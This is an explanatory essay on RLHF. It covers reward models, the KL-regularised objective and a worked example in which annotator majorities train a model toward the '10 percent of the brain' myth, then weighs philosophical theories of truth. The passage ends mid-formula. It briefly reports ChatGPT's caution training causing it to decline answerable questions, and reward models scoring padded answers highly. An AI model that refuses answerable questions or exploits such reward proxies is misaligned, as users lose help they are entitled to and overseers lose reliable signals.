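# What grounds correctness for models trained on human feedback?

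## How human feedback trains a model, and three meanings of "correct"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model towards the kind of answer people choose. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

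Developers mostly ask human raters which of two answers is better. Whether an answer is correct seems to be a separate question, but in the basic method this stage of training uses only the raters' choices. So it is unclear what makes the model's answer correct. It could be the raters' approval, the agreement they would reach after better inquiry, the facts, or the standards of whoever uses the answer. Each view has defenders, and much of their disagreement depends on what the training signal contains.

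### The training steps

The first stage of training, called pre-training, uses no ratings. A developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The resulting model continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with pre-training only, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had also gone through RLHF and other later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name and differ mostly in form.

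The classic method for the later training comes from InstructGPT, a model closely related to ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with OpenAI's pre-trained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people who write, compare or rate answers. The annotators first wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

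These pairs train the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the gap into a probability: a gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives nearly one. For each pair, the reward model's loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

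$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the answer they rejected, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score the reward model gives answer $y$. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$. The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises above the preferred answer's. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

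This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every answer's score doesn't change the result, so the scale has no natural zero and no point below which answers count as wrong. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the annotators' own sample answers averaged 0.

In the last step the language model answers a fresh batch of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm looks for the model that maximises

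$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the model as it stood before this step. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the answers that the model in training gives to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and rises as they part. The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$, which sets the price of moving away from the starting model. There is a reason to charge for it. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the reward model is accurate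 only about answers resembling those it learned from, and a model free to roam could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. (InstructGPT's objective had one more term, which kept up the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. It makes no difference to what follows.)

### A worked example: how much of the brain people use

Suppose a user asks what share of the brain people use. A model can answer "virtually all", which is true, or "about 10 percent", which is a common misconception. Ten annotators compare the two answers, and seven prefer "about 10 percent". Even careful annotators could make this mistake, since many people have heard that figure for years.

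The average loss over the ten comparisons is $-0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the false answer's score minus the true answer's score. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, so the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of the vote, $d = \ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

The effect on the language model follows from a formula that Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work, the exact solution of the objective above:

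$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we divide the probability of the false answer by that of the true one, so the final odds equal the starting odds times $e^{d/\beta}$. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.2, the final odds are $(7/3)^5$, or roughly 69 to 1, and the trained model gives the false answer about 99 percent of the time.

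Training has turned a 70 percent majority into near-unanimity because $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the model would reproduce the annotators' split exactly and give the false answer 70 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it would give the false answer 84 percent of the time. The result also depends on how the model answered before training. If it had begun by giving the true answer 99 times in 100, the same training at $\beta = 0.2$ would still leave it giving the false one about 41 percent of the time.

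Developers want some of this sharpening. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Preference training pushes a model towards one answer. Which answer depends on the annotators, because facts about the brain enter the calculation only through their ten votes. If seven of the ten had picked "virtually all", the same arithmetic would have produced the true answer 99 percent of the time.

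The example simplifies real training. A real reward model learns from all the prompts together, so its scores for the two brain answers would also reflect what annotators preferred elsewhere. If they had often favoured careful corrections of popular myths, some of that preference might carry over. For InstructGPT, a single contractor judged most comparisons, so there was usually no vote to count. Actual training also doesn't reach the exact optimum. The 99 percent is what the signal favours, not a forecast for any particular model.

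### Rewarded, approved and true

A "correct" answer may be the one that the reward model scores highest, the one that the annotators prefer, or one that is true. In the brain example, the reward model gives a high score to "about 10 percent" and the annotators approve of it, but it is false.

Reward and approval can differ too, because the reward model only predicts what people would choose. In a cross-check by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from about 72 percent of the time, and those of other annotators about 70 percent. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since the annotators often disagreed with each other. Some errors are systematic. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) called the model excessively wordy and attributed this partly to trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive. A reward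 model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores can rate a padded answer above a short one that annotators would choose if they saw both.

Approval, unlike truth, is also comparative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any global sense. An annotator who has to choose between "about 10 percent" and "about 20 percent" will approve a falsehood however much they know about brains. Many requests also have no factually correct answer. Text generation, such as writing a story, made up nearly 46 percent of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, while open-ended factual questions made up only about 12 percent. For a story about a frog, it is much more plausible that correctness is just approval.

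Technical terms can hide the difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* and later papers assume that people's choices reflect a hidden score, which *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) calls the "ground truth" reward. The term refers to the preferences that generated the data, not to the facts. In the brain example, this ground truth favours the answer "about 10 percent".

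### InstructGPT's instructions on truthfulness

OpenAI did ask its annotators to consider truth. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published define a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. One example is a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She did not, so the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." For most tasks, annotators were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could favour the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice.

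Those rules were for the final evaluation, however. When the same team collected its training data, it had annotators put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The team described the evaluation's priorities as "what we really care about", but the people whose choices shaped InstructGPT had followed a different order.

The stricter order probably would not have fixed the brain answer. An annotator who believes the 10 percent figure will pick that answer even when sincerely trying to prefer accurate information. An instruction to favour the truth changes what annotators aim for, but they can still judge accuracy only from what they know and whatever they look up.

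In 2022, OpenAI explained why ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, acknowledging that there was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning. It added that training for caution made the model decline questions it could answer, and that human-written demonstrations were misleading because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the demonstrator knows. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, similarly thought RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

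These remarks describe earlier practice. By late 2026, according to Lambert, human comparisons are one of several sources of feedback used in training. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, and AI feedback, in which a model does the judging. Some train a specialist model for each of several fields, then merge the specialists' skills into a single model. Human comparisons are still in use, as is the objective with its $\beta$ term. OpenAI's remark no longer fits training as a whole, but it still fits a reward model that learns only from preferences.

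### What makes an answer correct, and what is evidence that it is

One can treat the seven votes for "about 10 percent" as evidence that the answer is correct, or as the ground of its correctness, meaning that being correct consists in being approved. If the votes are evidence, agreement raises the odds that an answer is right because people know a fair amount, though here it misleads, and brain scans would be a better guide. If the votes are the ground, "about 10 percent" is the correct answer and the three dissenters are wrong. The choice affects how one describes an improvement in training. Suppose a developer replaces the ten annotators with ten neurologists. Someone who takes approval as evidence will say that the developer now has better evidence about the same fact. Someone who takes it as the ground has to say that the correct answer itself has changed, unless they held all along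 that only expert or well-informed approval counts.

Whether an answer is false is a separate question from whose standard it fails to meet. A model that produces "about 10 percent" may have made a mistake, as a pupil does. Or it may be a device that gives people a false sentence, as a stopped clock gives them the wrong time, and the only standard is theirs. A person can hold that facts about brains make the answer false and still deny that the model has fallen short of any standard of its own. Ouyang and colleagues met a practical form of this problem. They reasoned that to measure honesty they would have to compare the model's output with its "belief" about the right answer, which they had no way to infer, so they measured whether its statements were true instead.

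Philosophers' accounts of truth bear on what grounds correctness. On the correspondence account, a statement is true if it matches a fact in the world. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, trace this account to Aristotle, who held that to speak truly is to say of what is that it is. On a consensus account, a statement is true if people agree on it, or would agree under suitable conditions. Arai and Tsugawa propose an account of this kind for language models and base it partly on RLHF. On pragmatist accounts, a true belief is one that would hold up however far people investigated, or one that proves reliable to act on. Deflationary accounts hold that truth has no deeper nature, so to say it is true that people use virtually all of their brains is just to say that they do.

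None of the four theories has to count "about 10 percent" as true. The correspondence theorist and the deflationist will both settle the question by looking at the brain. A pragmatist can reply that the figure did not survive investigation. The case is harder for the consensus theorist, but seven contractors out of ten are not a consensus, and a theory that requires agreement under good conditions can discount people who are repeating a myth. The example does rule out the crude view that whatever most raters choose is true because they chose it. Anyone who wants to ground correctness in agreement needs a way to discount the seven votes without checking them against the facts about brains, because that check would ground correctness in the facts instead.

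## The view that correctness is settled by agreement between people and models

Arai and Tsugawa argue that people and text-only language models settle what is correct by reaching agreement in their exchanges with each other. They think there is no other standard of correctness for these models. Their argument draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning through the rules people hold one another to when they make claims and ask for reasons.

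### From rainbow-coloured apples to consensus

Arai and Tsugawa identify three ways a text-only model might have contact with the world: its training text, human feedback, and whatever people type during a conversation. People can change all three at will. If someone replaced every instance of "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored," the model would probably come to believe that apples are rainbow-colored. If annotators kept giving its ethical answers poor ratings, it would probably begin to give unethical ones. So nothing guarantees that what the model has learned matches the world.

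Arai and Tsugawa conclude that truth as correspondence is of no use for such a model. They draw on the pragmatist Charles Peirce, as the philosopher Cheryl Misak presents him. On this account, people would have to step outside their own beliefs to compare a belief with the world as it is apart from all belief, and no one can do that. If "true" meant correspondence, nobody could apply the word, so we had better use it in another sense. Arai and Tsugawa also reject a private standard on which each speaker settles truth alone. That leaves a public standard, the dialogue between models and people.

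In the last step of their argument, a correct claim is one that a speaker ought to make, and what a conversational model ought to say depends on people's preferences and on the reward model fitted to them. Negative feedback works as a sanction, a practical way of treating a sentence as improper, and this shared practice establishes what is correct. They call this a consensus theory of truth. On this theory, a model that outputs "It is true that apples are red" is only expressing its commitment to that sentence within the conversation.

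### Commitment, entitlement and keeping score

In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom compares an assertion to a move in a game. Someone who asserts "The swatch is red" takes on a commitment. She should also accept that the swatch is coloured, and be ready to give a reason if asked. A parrot can make the same sounds without committing itself to anything, because it doesn't grasp what follows from them. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, since entitlement depends on having adequate grounds. Brandom calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green."

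To follow a conversation, each participant has to track what the others have committed themselves to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. Brandom, in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, calls this deontic scorekeeping, because the score records duties and permissions. Suppose a user treats a model as a participant, and it says that people use about 10 percent of their brains. The user can count the model as also committed to the claim that most of the brain does nothing. If the user then cites scans that show activity throughout the brain, and the model has no answer, the user stops counting it as entitled to that claim, but it remains committed to the claim until it withdraws it.

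Arai and Tsugawa take the idea of a sanction from Brandom's main statement of the theory, the 1994 book *Making It Explicit*. Brandom asks there how a community could treat conduct as incorrect before it had words for its rules. It could beat offenders with sticks or bar them from something they would otherwise be free to do. A low rating is supposed to be a milder sanction of the same kind.

### Rorty, Gubelmann, and Coeckelbergh and Gunkel

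Richard Rorty, Brandom's teacher, argued against correspondence on grounds that aren't specific to machines. He held that people can justify a belief only with other beliefs, because an experience gives no reason for anything until someone puts it into words. In *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* he added the pragmatist test that a real difference should show up in practice. Someone who doubts whether a belief is true can only ask whether it is well justified, by looking for more evidence or listening to objections. Aiming at truth and aiming at justification are therefore the same activity, so Rorty thought inquirers could drop truth as a goal and try to justify their beliefs to their peers.

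Human feedback illustrates Rorty's point. An annotator told to choose the true answer and one told to choose the best-supported answer will both read, look things up and choose in much the same way. Brandom grants that only an omniscient being could follow a rule to make only true claims. But two goals can call for the same behaviour and still differ in what counts as reaching them. Rorty himself kept a cautionary use of "true", in which a belief can be justified to everyone now and still not be true. He took the caution to mean that a better audience may raise objections nobody has yet thought of.

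On that reading, seven contractors don't settle the question about the brain, because neurologists would be a better audience. It is hard to explain why they would be better without mentioning that they have studied brains. Rorty could reply that studying brains is just what our community counts as good justification in this field. This position is coherent, but it replaces a poll of annotators with a community that already has demanding standards of evidence.

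Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, applies Brandom's ideas to a different problem, whether models trained on text can grasp meaning at all. He argues that words get their meaning from the norms by which a community uses them, and that those norms leave patterns in text that a model can pick up. He is answering a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two people on separate islands talk by telegraph and a clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts impersonating one of them. A bear then attacks the other islander, who begs for advice on fighting it off with sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann replies that the octopus only needs more conversation, and could give good advice if it had also listened to two islanders who were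 expert at fending off bears and talked of nothing else.

If Gubelmann is right, a text-only model's sentences can have their ordinary meanings, but it doesn't follow that agreement makes them true. In his example, norms of use let people use the sentence "this is a dog" to claim that the thing in front of them is a dog. Whether it is one depends on the animal. Similarly, if the bear experts had agreed on a technique that doesn't work, the octopus would have passed it on, and it would have failed when the islander tried it.

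Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, extend the social idea to truth. In a 2023 article on ChatGPT, they question the contrast between appearance and reality behind complaints that its text merely looks meaningful or true. On their account, people negotiate truth socially, and a text's standing depends on what readers make of it. This describes fairly well how claims come to be accepted, but it conflicts with how people talk about negotiations that went wrong. They normally say that they had agreed on something false. If truth were just the outcome of the negotiation, they could say only that the outcome had since changed.

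### Whether tampering shows that nothing else is the standard

The apples case shows that a text-only model depends on people for its information. Most of us also depend on people for what we know about Napoleon. Forgers could in principle have altered every book on him, and we would then have the wrong date for his death. No one concludes from this that the books make the date correct. Arai and Tsugawa have shown that nothing guarantees a match between model and world, which is a point about how far to trust the model. To reach their conclusion, they would need the further premise that a standard applies to a system only if nobody can tamper with the system's access to it. That premise would rule out nearly all human knowledge of history.

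Their description of the case also relies on the standard they want to replace. They write that people can easily distort the truths that reach the model, but the swapped sentence is a distortion only if apples are not rainbow-coloured. The Peirce argument doesn't help, since it applies to people as much as to models, and people can still check an apple's colour by looking at it even though they can't step outside all their beliefs.

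Agreement in use fixes what words mean, but given those meanings, the colour of apples decides whether a sentence about it is true. Suppose the prankster had replaced the word "red" everywhere, so that the training text described blood, fire engines and apples alike as "rainbow-colored". The model would then have learned an unusual word for red, and anyone who shared that usage would find its remarks about apples true. In the original example, the prankster changes only the sentence about apples, so "rainbow-colored" keeps its usual meaning and the model learns something false.

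The internal states of a text-only model may not be about apples at all, in which case they can't be false of apples. Whether training can connect such states to the world is a question for the factual view. Even if it can't, the model's output is still an English sentence about apples, and a user who accepts a false one ends up with a false belief about apples.

### Reward as sanction or as cause

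In training, an annotator's choice affects the model only through the reward model's scores, and the model never receives it as criticism. Engineers can describe every step of the process without using the word "incorrect", just as they can describe how a dam changes a river's course without saying that it corrects the river. In a passage that Arai and Tsugawa quote, Brandom raises the same worry about any theory that reduces norms to patterns of behaviour, warning that such theories may lose the distinction between "what is done and what is correct or ought to be done".

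The form of the feedback adds to the difficulty. In the basic method, annotators compare answers, and they may reject a true answer because the other one is also true and is clearer. The same answer can be rejected in one comparison and preferred in the next. If every rejection were a sanction against the answer itself, the model both ought and ought not to give that answer. A plain rating of "good" or "bad", which Arai and Tsugawa also mention, comes closer to what they need.

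They take their reply to the worry about causes from the philosopher Szymon Sapalski, who draws on a distinction made by the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart. An outside observer can report that cars usually stop when the light turns red. The drivers themselves treat the red light as a reason to stop, and they criticise people who drive through it. Sapalski applies this distinction to rules of language: members of a community follow them as norms, while an outsider can describe the same practice in terms of dispositions. A reward could then be a physical cause under the outsider's description and a sanction under the members' description.

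The reply does remove one objection. A mechanical process can also be part of a practice with rules, and Arai and Tsugawa are right that nothing supernatural has to be added. But it leaves open whether the model is like a driver or like the traffic light, which plays a part in the practice and follows no rules of the road. They concede that it needs further investigation whether models use concepts in reasoning, as Brandom requires of a rational speaker. They also concede a mismatch between his theory, which deals in whole propositions, and a network that computes with continuous quantities. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, observes that John Searle's old case against computer understanding can start from the same concern with use and context as Gubelmann's, and reach the opposite verdict by denying that a computer is the kind of thing that can take part. (Those who deny that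 models can keep score come up again with the users' view.)

Some of this trouble comes from Brandom's theory itself, not from applying it to machines. Leonardo Marchettoni argues that Brandom's talk of treating conduct as correct translates without loss into talk of dispositions. *Implicit Norms* defends Brandom against a similar criticism by Anandi Hattiangadi, arguing that a proper understanding of sanctions answers it. If Marchettoni is right, Arai and Tsugawa can't rely on Brandom for a secure distinction between norms and dispositions.

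Another of Hart's examples tells against the consensus theory. In a game with an official scorer, the scorer's ruling is final, but it can still be wrong, because the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. Arai and Tsugawa's theory turns human feedback into scorer's discretion. But OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to consider whether an answer was accurate, which makes sense only if their choices can be mistaken. The theory also doesn't match how annotators see their own choices, since someone who picks "about 10 percent" believes she is choosing the correct answer about the brain.

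### How a whole community can be wrong, according to Brandom

Brandom distinguishes two ways of appraising a claim, by whether the speaker's evidence entitled her to make it and by whether things are as she says they are. An annotator who read the 10 percent figure in a respectable magazine may deserve no blame for choosing it, but the figure is still false. Brandom treats explaining the second kind of appraisal as a basic test of any theory of meaning.

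His own explanation uses only commitment, entitlement and incompatibility. A speaker may properly assert "The swatch is red" whenever she may properly assert "The claim that the swatch is red is properly assertible by me now," and vice versa, so a theory based only on when people may say things can't distinguish the two claims. But they are incompatible with different things. "Rational beings never evolved" is compatible with the first claim but not the second, since there would be nobody to assert anything. If there is no swatch, and something is stimulating the speaker's optic nerve just as a red swatch would, that is incompatible with the first claim, but she may still have every reason to make it. So the claim that the swatch is red is not a claim about anyone's right to say things.

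The test also distinguishes "People use about 10 percent of their brains" from "Most annotators prefer the answer 'about 10 percent'" in the brain example. If the annotators had refused to rate answers, the second sentence would be false, but the truth of the first would be unaffected. Scans that show activity throughout the brain count against the first but not the second. By Brandom's own rules, then, it is a bad inference to conclude that the answer is true because annotators approve of it. He calls the general principle, that whatever someone is entitled to claim about the swatch is so, "very implausible".

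Brandom does not let the community decide what is correct either. In *Making It Explicit*, each speaker keeps score on every other, and no one's score is official, not even the majority's. *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, his reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, describes the practice of making claims as answerable to facts that do not in general get their conceptual structure from that practice. Arai and Tsugawa side with Habermas, who objected that Brandom was not entitled to make claims about the world "in itself", and they leave open whether Brandom's view of the world is compatible with theirs. They keep his account of the social practice but give up the part of his view that allows everyone to be wrong.

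They could answer that Brandom never justified that part of his theory. Kiryushchenko (2016) reports general agreement in the literature that Brandom's account of objectivity has unresolved problems, above all in explaining how what every member of a community takes to be correct could differ from what is correct. Marchettoni thinks the account fails on this point. The complaint has some merit. The swatch argument shows that people treat claims about colours and claims about speakers as excluding different things, but those exclusions come from the practice itself, and a critic can ask what makes the practice right about them. If the critics are right, though, Brandom's theory fails a test he set for it. That would be a reason to look for a better theory of truth, but it would not support the idea that agreement is enough for correctness.

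### Models with cameras, tools and search

Arai and Tsugawa limit their claims to text-only models and suggest in a note that the discussion can extend to models with perception. Brandom counts reports of what one sees as moves in the game, although they are not inferred from other sentences. Arai and Tsugawa say a text-only model may fit only a narrower version of the theory that admits only relations between sentences. Brandom considers that version plausible at most for some abstract mathematical concepts. So even for text-only models, they rely on a version of the theory that its founder rejects for words like "apple" and "red".

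The extension is also harder than the note suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, remark that models increasingly handle images or sound as well as text, and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools. A photograph of a red apple reaches such a model without anyone first describing the colour in words. Someone could doctor the photograph, just as someone could paint the apple to fool a human observer. Whether a program that the model writes and runs will crash doesn't depend on what annotators like, though a web search mostly returns more of what people have written.

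The argument's causal claim, that feedback shapes what a model says, still holds. If annotators reward "Apples are rainbow-colored" often enough, a model with a camera may learn to say it in front of a red apple. But the camera's picture counts against that answer, which removes the reason for thinking that only feedback could. A theory that recognises only feedback has to treat the picture as irrelevant.

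### The verdict on the brain example

Arai and Tsugawa base the correctness of a model's sentences on people's feedback and the reward model built from it. Taken literally, their view makes "about 10 percent" the correct answer for the model in the example, because of the seven votes. It can also make the same answer both correct and incorrect, because a reward model's scores sometimes differ from annotators' preferences, as they can with padded answers.

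A looser reading is more charitable and fits their emphasis on public dialogue. The practice might include everyone who talks with the model or about it, so neurologists, textbook writers and sceptical users could all object. "About 10 percent" would then be incorrect because of the reasons these people give, which concern scans and injuries rather than what anyone has approved.

For many other requests, the strict reading is reasonable. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge the criticism that Brandom's theory gives assertion too much importance compared with other uses of language. A greeting or a story about a frog makes no claim about the world that could be false, so its correctness may consist only in the approval of the people it is meant for. Although the agreement view began as a theory of truth, it fits these cases best.

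On factual questions, the looser reading works only while someone objects to false claims. If everyone believed the 10 percent figure, it would count as correct under this view until someone persuaded them otherwise. A defender can avoid this by appealing to the agreement people would reach with more evidence and better discussion, as Peirce and Habermas did in different ways.

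## The view that correctness is what inquiry would settle on in the end

On the long-run view, a true answer is one that people would accept if they inquired far enough or well enough. Today's annotators, and everyone else alive, can then all be wrong about the brain, because better inquiry might lead people to reject their answer. The view still ties truth to agreement, but not to the agreement of any existing group. Charles Peirce proposed it in the 1870s. Hilary Putnam and Jürgen Habermas later defended versions of it, and both gave them up.

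### Peirce's account, from fate to hope

Peirce asked what practical difference it makes to call a belief true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), his answer was that a true belief withstands further inquiry. In 1878 he defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which one astronomer may measure from the transits of Venus and another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their figures differ at first, but as each improves the method, their results converge on a value that neither of them chose.

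Peirce allowed that human perversity could make everyone accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts, as Hookway recounts in *Truth and Reality*. He replied that inquiry would then not have gone far enough. If another species took it up after our extinction, the true opinion would be the one its members eventually reached. By 1908 he was writing that truth is the satisfaction people would find if they pushed inquiry to its end, not any satisfaction they actually find. So the 10 percent figure would still be false even if every human believed it until our extinction.

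Hookway thinks Peirce was too confident that inquirers would recover from their mistakes. Astronomers use what they already believe to improve their methods, and if those beliefs are badly wrong, careful work can take them further from the truth. An annotator who looks up the brain figure has the same problem if she finds five websites that all copied it from one another.

Peirce weakened the claim after 1880. In 1878 he wrote that the followers of science were "fully persuaded" that investigation would settle every question it could be applied to. When he planned to republish the essay in 1903, he changed this to "animated by the cheerful hope". He also limited the hope to questions that someone is seriously investigating. A person trying to discover how much of the brain people use, for example, has to hope there is an answer that anyone who investigated properly would reach.

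In the 1878 version, truth is the fated opinion, so agreement at the end of inquiry grounds correctness. The later version is a different kind of theory, because it describes an attitude that makes it reasonable to inquire. An annotator can hope that further research will vindicate her choice without thinking that the vindication would make it right.

### Misak on beliefs that answer to the facts

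Misak (2026) defends a modern version of this view in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*. She calls a true belief "indefeasible", meaning that neither experience nor argument would overturn it however much longer we investigated. She also holds, with Peirce, that a belief has to be answerable to something. Someone who discovers that her belief depends on a circumstance "extraneous to the facts" will start to doubt it.

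Agreement therefore counts only if it came about in the right way. Misak takes this requirement from the British philosopher David Wiggins, who held that when people converge on a truth, the best explanation is that things are as they believe. She gives the example of her own belief that the Covid-19 virus was rare in Lethbridge, Alberta, on a particular day in July 2020. Her belief was aimed at the truth if she held it because the virus was rare there, but it was closer to wishful thinking if she held it only because she wanted to visit her parents in Lethbridge.

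The requirement gives a good reason to discount the seven votes for "about 10 percent", because those annotators would have heard the figure whatever brains were like. Neurologists agree because of their scans, which would have looked different if most of the brain did nothing. A developer can apply the requirement without waiting for the end of inquiry.

It does rely on facts about brains, though. To explain the neurologists' agreement by the brain's activity is already to assert that the brain is active. Misak can accept this, because she isn't trying to define truth in other terms. She follows the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who considered it a truism that a belief that something is the case is true if it is the case, and then asked what merit we ascribe to a belief by calling it true. In one of Ramsey's examples, a man who believes in hell avoids whatever would send him there.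 This benefits him if hell exists, but otherwise he has only missed some enjoyment.

On a question like the one about the brain, Misak's position is hard to tell apart from the factual view. The two differ more on questions where it is unclear what a fact would be. She thinks we can judge it true that fewer people would have caught Covid-19 if Boris Johnson had imposed vaccine mandates and kept mask rules in spring 2022, but that a similar claim about the emergency meetings he missed in 2020 is probably too complicated to assess. She also thinks there may be no single right answer about which charity should get her $1,000, but that it would be wrong to give the money to a neo-Nazi party. People ask language models questions of all these kinds. If Misak is right, a developer shouldn't assume that every question has one correct answer, or that all the answers are matters of taste.

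### How Putnam and Habermas changed their minds

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that truth is an idealised kind of rational acceptability. A statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for knowing. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which physicists can't build but can approximate and use in their reasoning.

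Putnam later rejected this kind of account. Hookway reports one of his objections, which concerns whether Caesar sneezed three times on the day he first crossed to England. If truth is what inquiry would settle on, the answer depends on what evidence turns up in future, but surely it depends on what Caesar did that day. Putnam came to think that philosophers should approach realism through perception. People see and touch the things around them, so philosophers don't need to explain reality as whatever ideal inquirers would accept.

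In his work of the 1970s, Habermas described the ideal conditions as a discussion where everyone may speak and object on equal terms and only the better argument sways them. A claim is true if everyone could agree to it in such a discussion. Annotation for InstructGPT was far from this, since most comparisons had one judge and nobody to object. But fair discussion isn't enough either. Ten people who all believe the 10 percent figure and have no access to a scan could discuss it freely and equally and all still believe it.

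In *Truth and Justification* (1999), Habermas stopped identifying truth with ideal agreement. Eppler and Heil outline his later account in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models*. On this account, people ordinarily act on certainties they don't question. When a practice breaks down, a certainty becomes a claim they have to defend with arguments. A surgeon who thought that nine tenths of the brain was idle would soon injure patients, even if all her colleagues agreed with her. She would learn from the injuries that she had made a mistake, and argument could then help her find it.

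Both philosophers had wanted truth to be something human reasoning can reach, and both decided that this didn't require truth to consist in agreement. Their changes of mind don't refute the theory.

### Price on why disagreement matters

Rorty's demand for a practical difference applies to the long-run view too. Erraticus' *Rortian Liberalism and the Problem of Truth* sides with him against Misak and argues that the burden is on her to name something people do out of a desire for truth but would not do out of a desire for justification.

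The philosopher Huw Price offered an answer in *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003). Imagine a community whose members criticise one another only for being insincere or for having poor grounds. Two of them see different evidence and sincerely reach opposite conclusions, each with good grounds. Neither has done anything wrong by the community's standards, so they can leave it there, like two people who prefer different flavours of ice cream. Now suppose the community also counts a claim as mistaken if it isn't true, even if it is sincere and well supported. Because the two disagree, at least one of them must be mistaken, which gives both a reason to keep arguing.

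When ten annotators split seven to three, a developer who records the vote and trains on it is treating them like members of the first community. A developer who takes the split as a sign that somebody has made a mistake, and sends the question to be checked, is applying a norm of truth. Rorty's defender could reply that annotators would also keep arguing if they had to justify their choices to each other, and not just to themselves. But they would argue only until they all agreed, whereas a norm of truth lets them still ask whether all ten are wrong.

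Price's argument leaves open what truth is. People would have the same reason to keep arguing whether they thought of truth as fit with the facts or as what survives inquiry.

### Better conditions and larger samples

The accounts that tie truth to ideal judgement share a general form:

*An answer is correct if and only if judges in conditions C would endorse it.*

Peirce in 1878 took C to be inquiry without limit, and the earlier Habermas took it to be free and equal discussion. In model training, C could be more modest. Annotators might have a day for each question instead of a few minutes, or have access to the relevant studies. They might be specialists, or hear the best case for each answer before choosing. On questions of value, they might have time to consider whether they would stand by their first reaction.

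These improvements do different things. More time helps only if the annotator can find good sources, and a debate about the brain helps only if one side knows about the scans. By reflecting, someone can discover that two of her moral opinions conflict, but she won't learn anything about neurons that way.

Hiring more annotators doesn't improve the conditions at all. Suppose that 70 percent of the people a developer could recruit would choose "about 10 percent". The share in a random sample of $n$ people has a standard error (its typical distance from the true share) of

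$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

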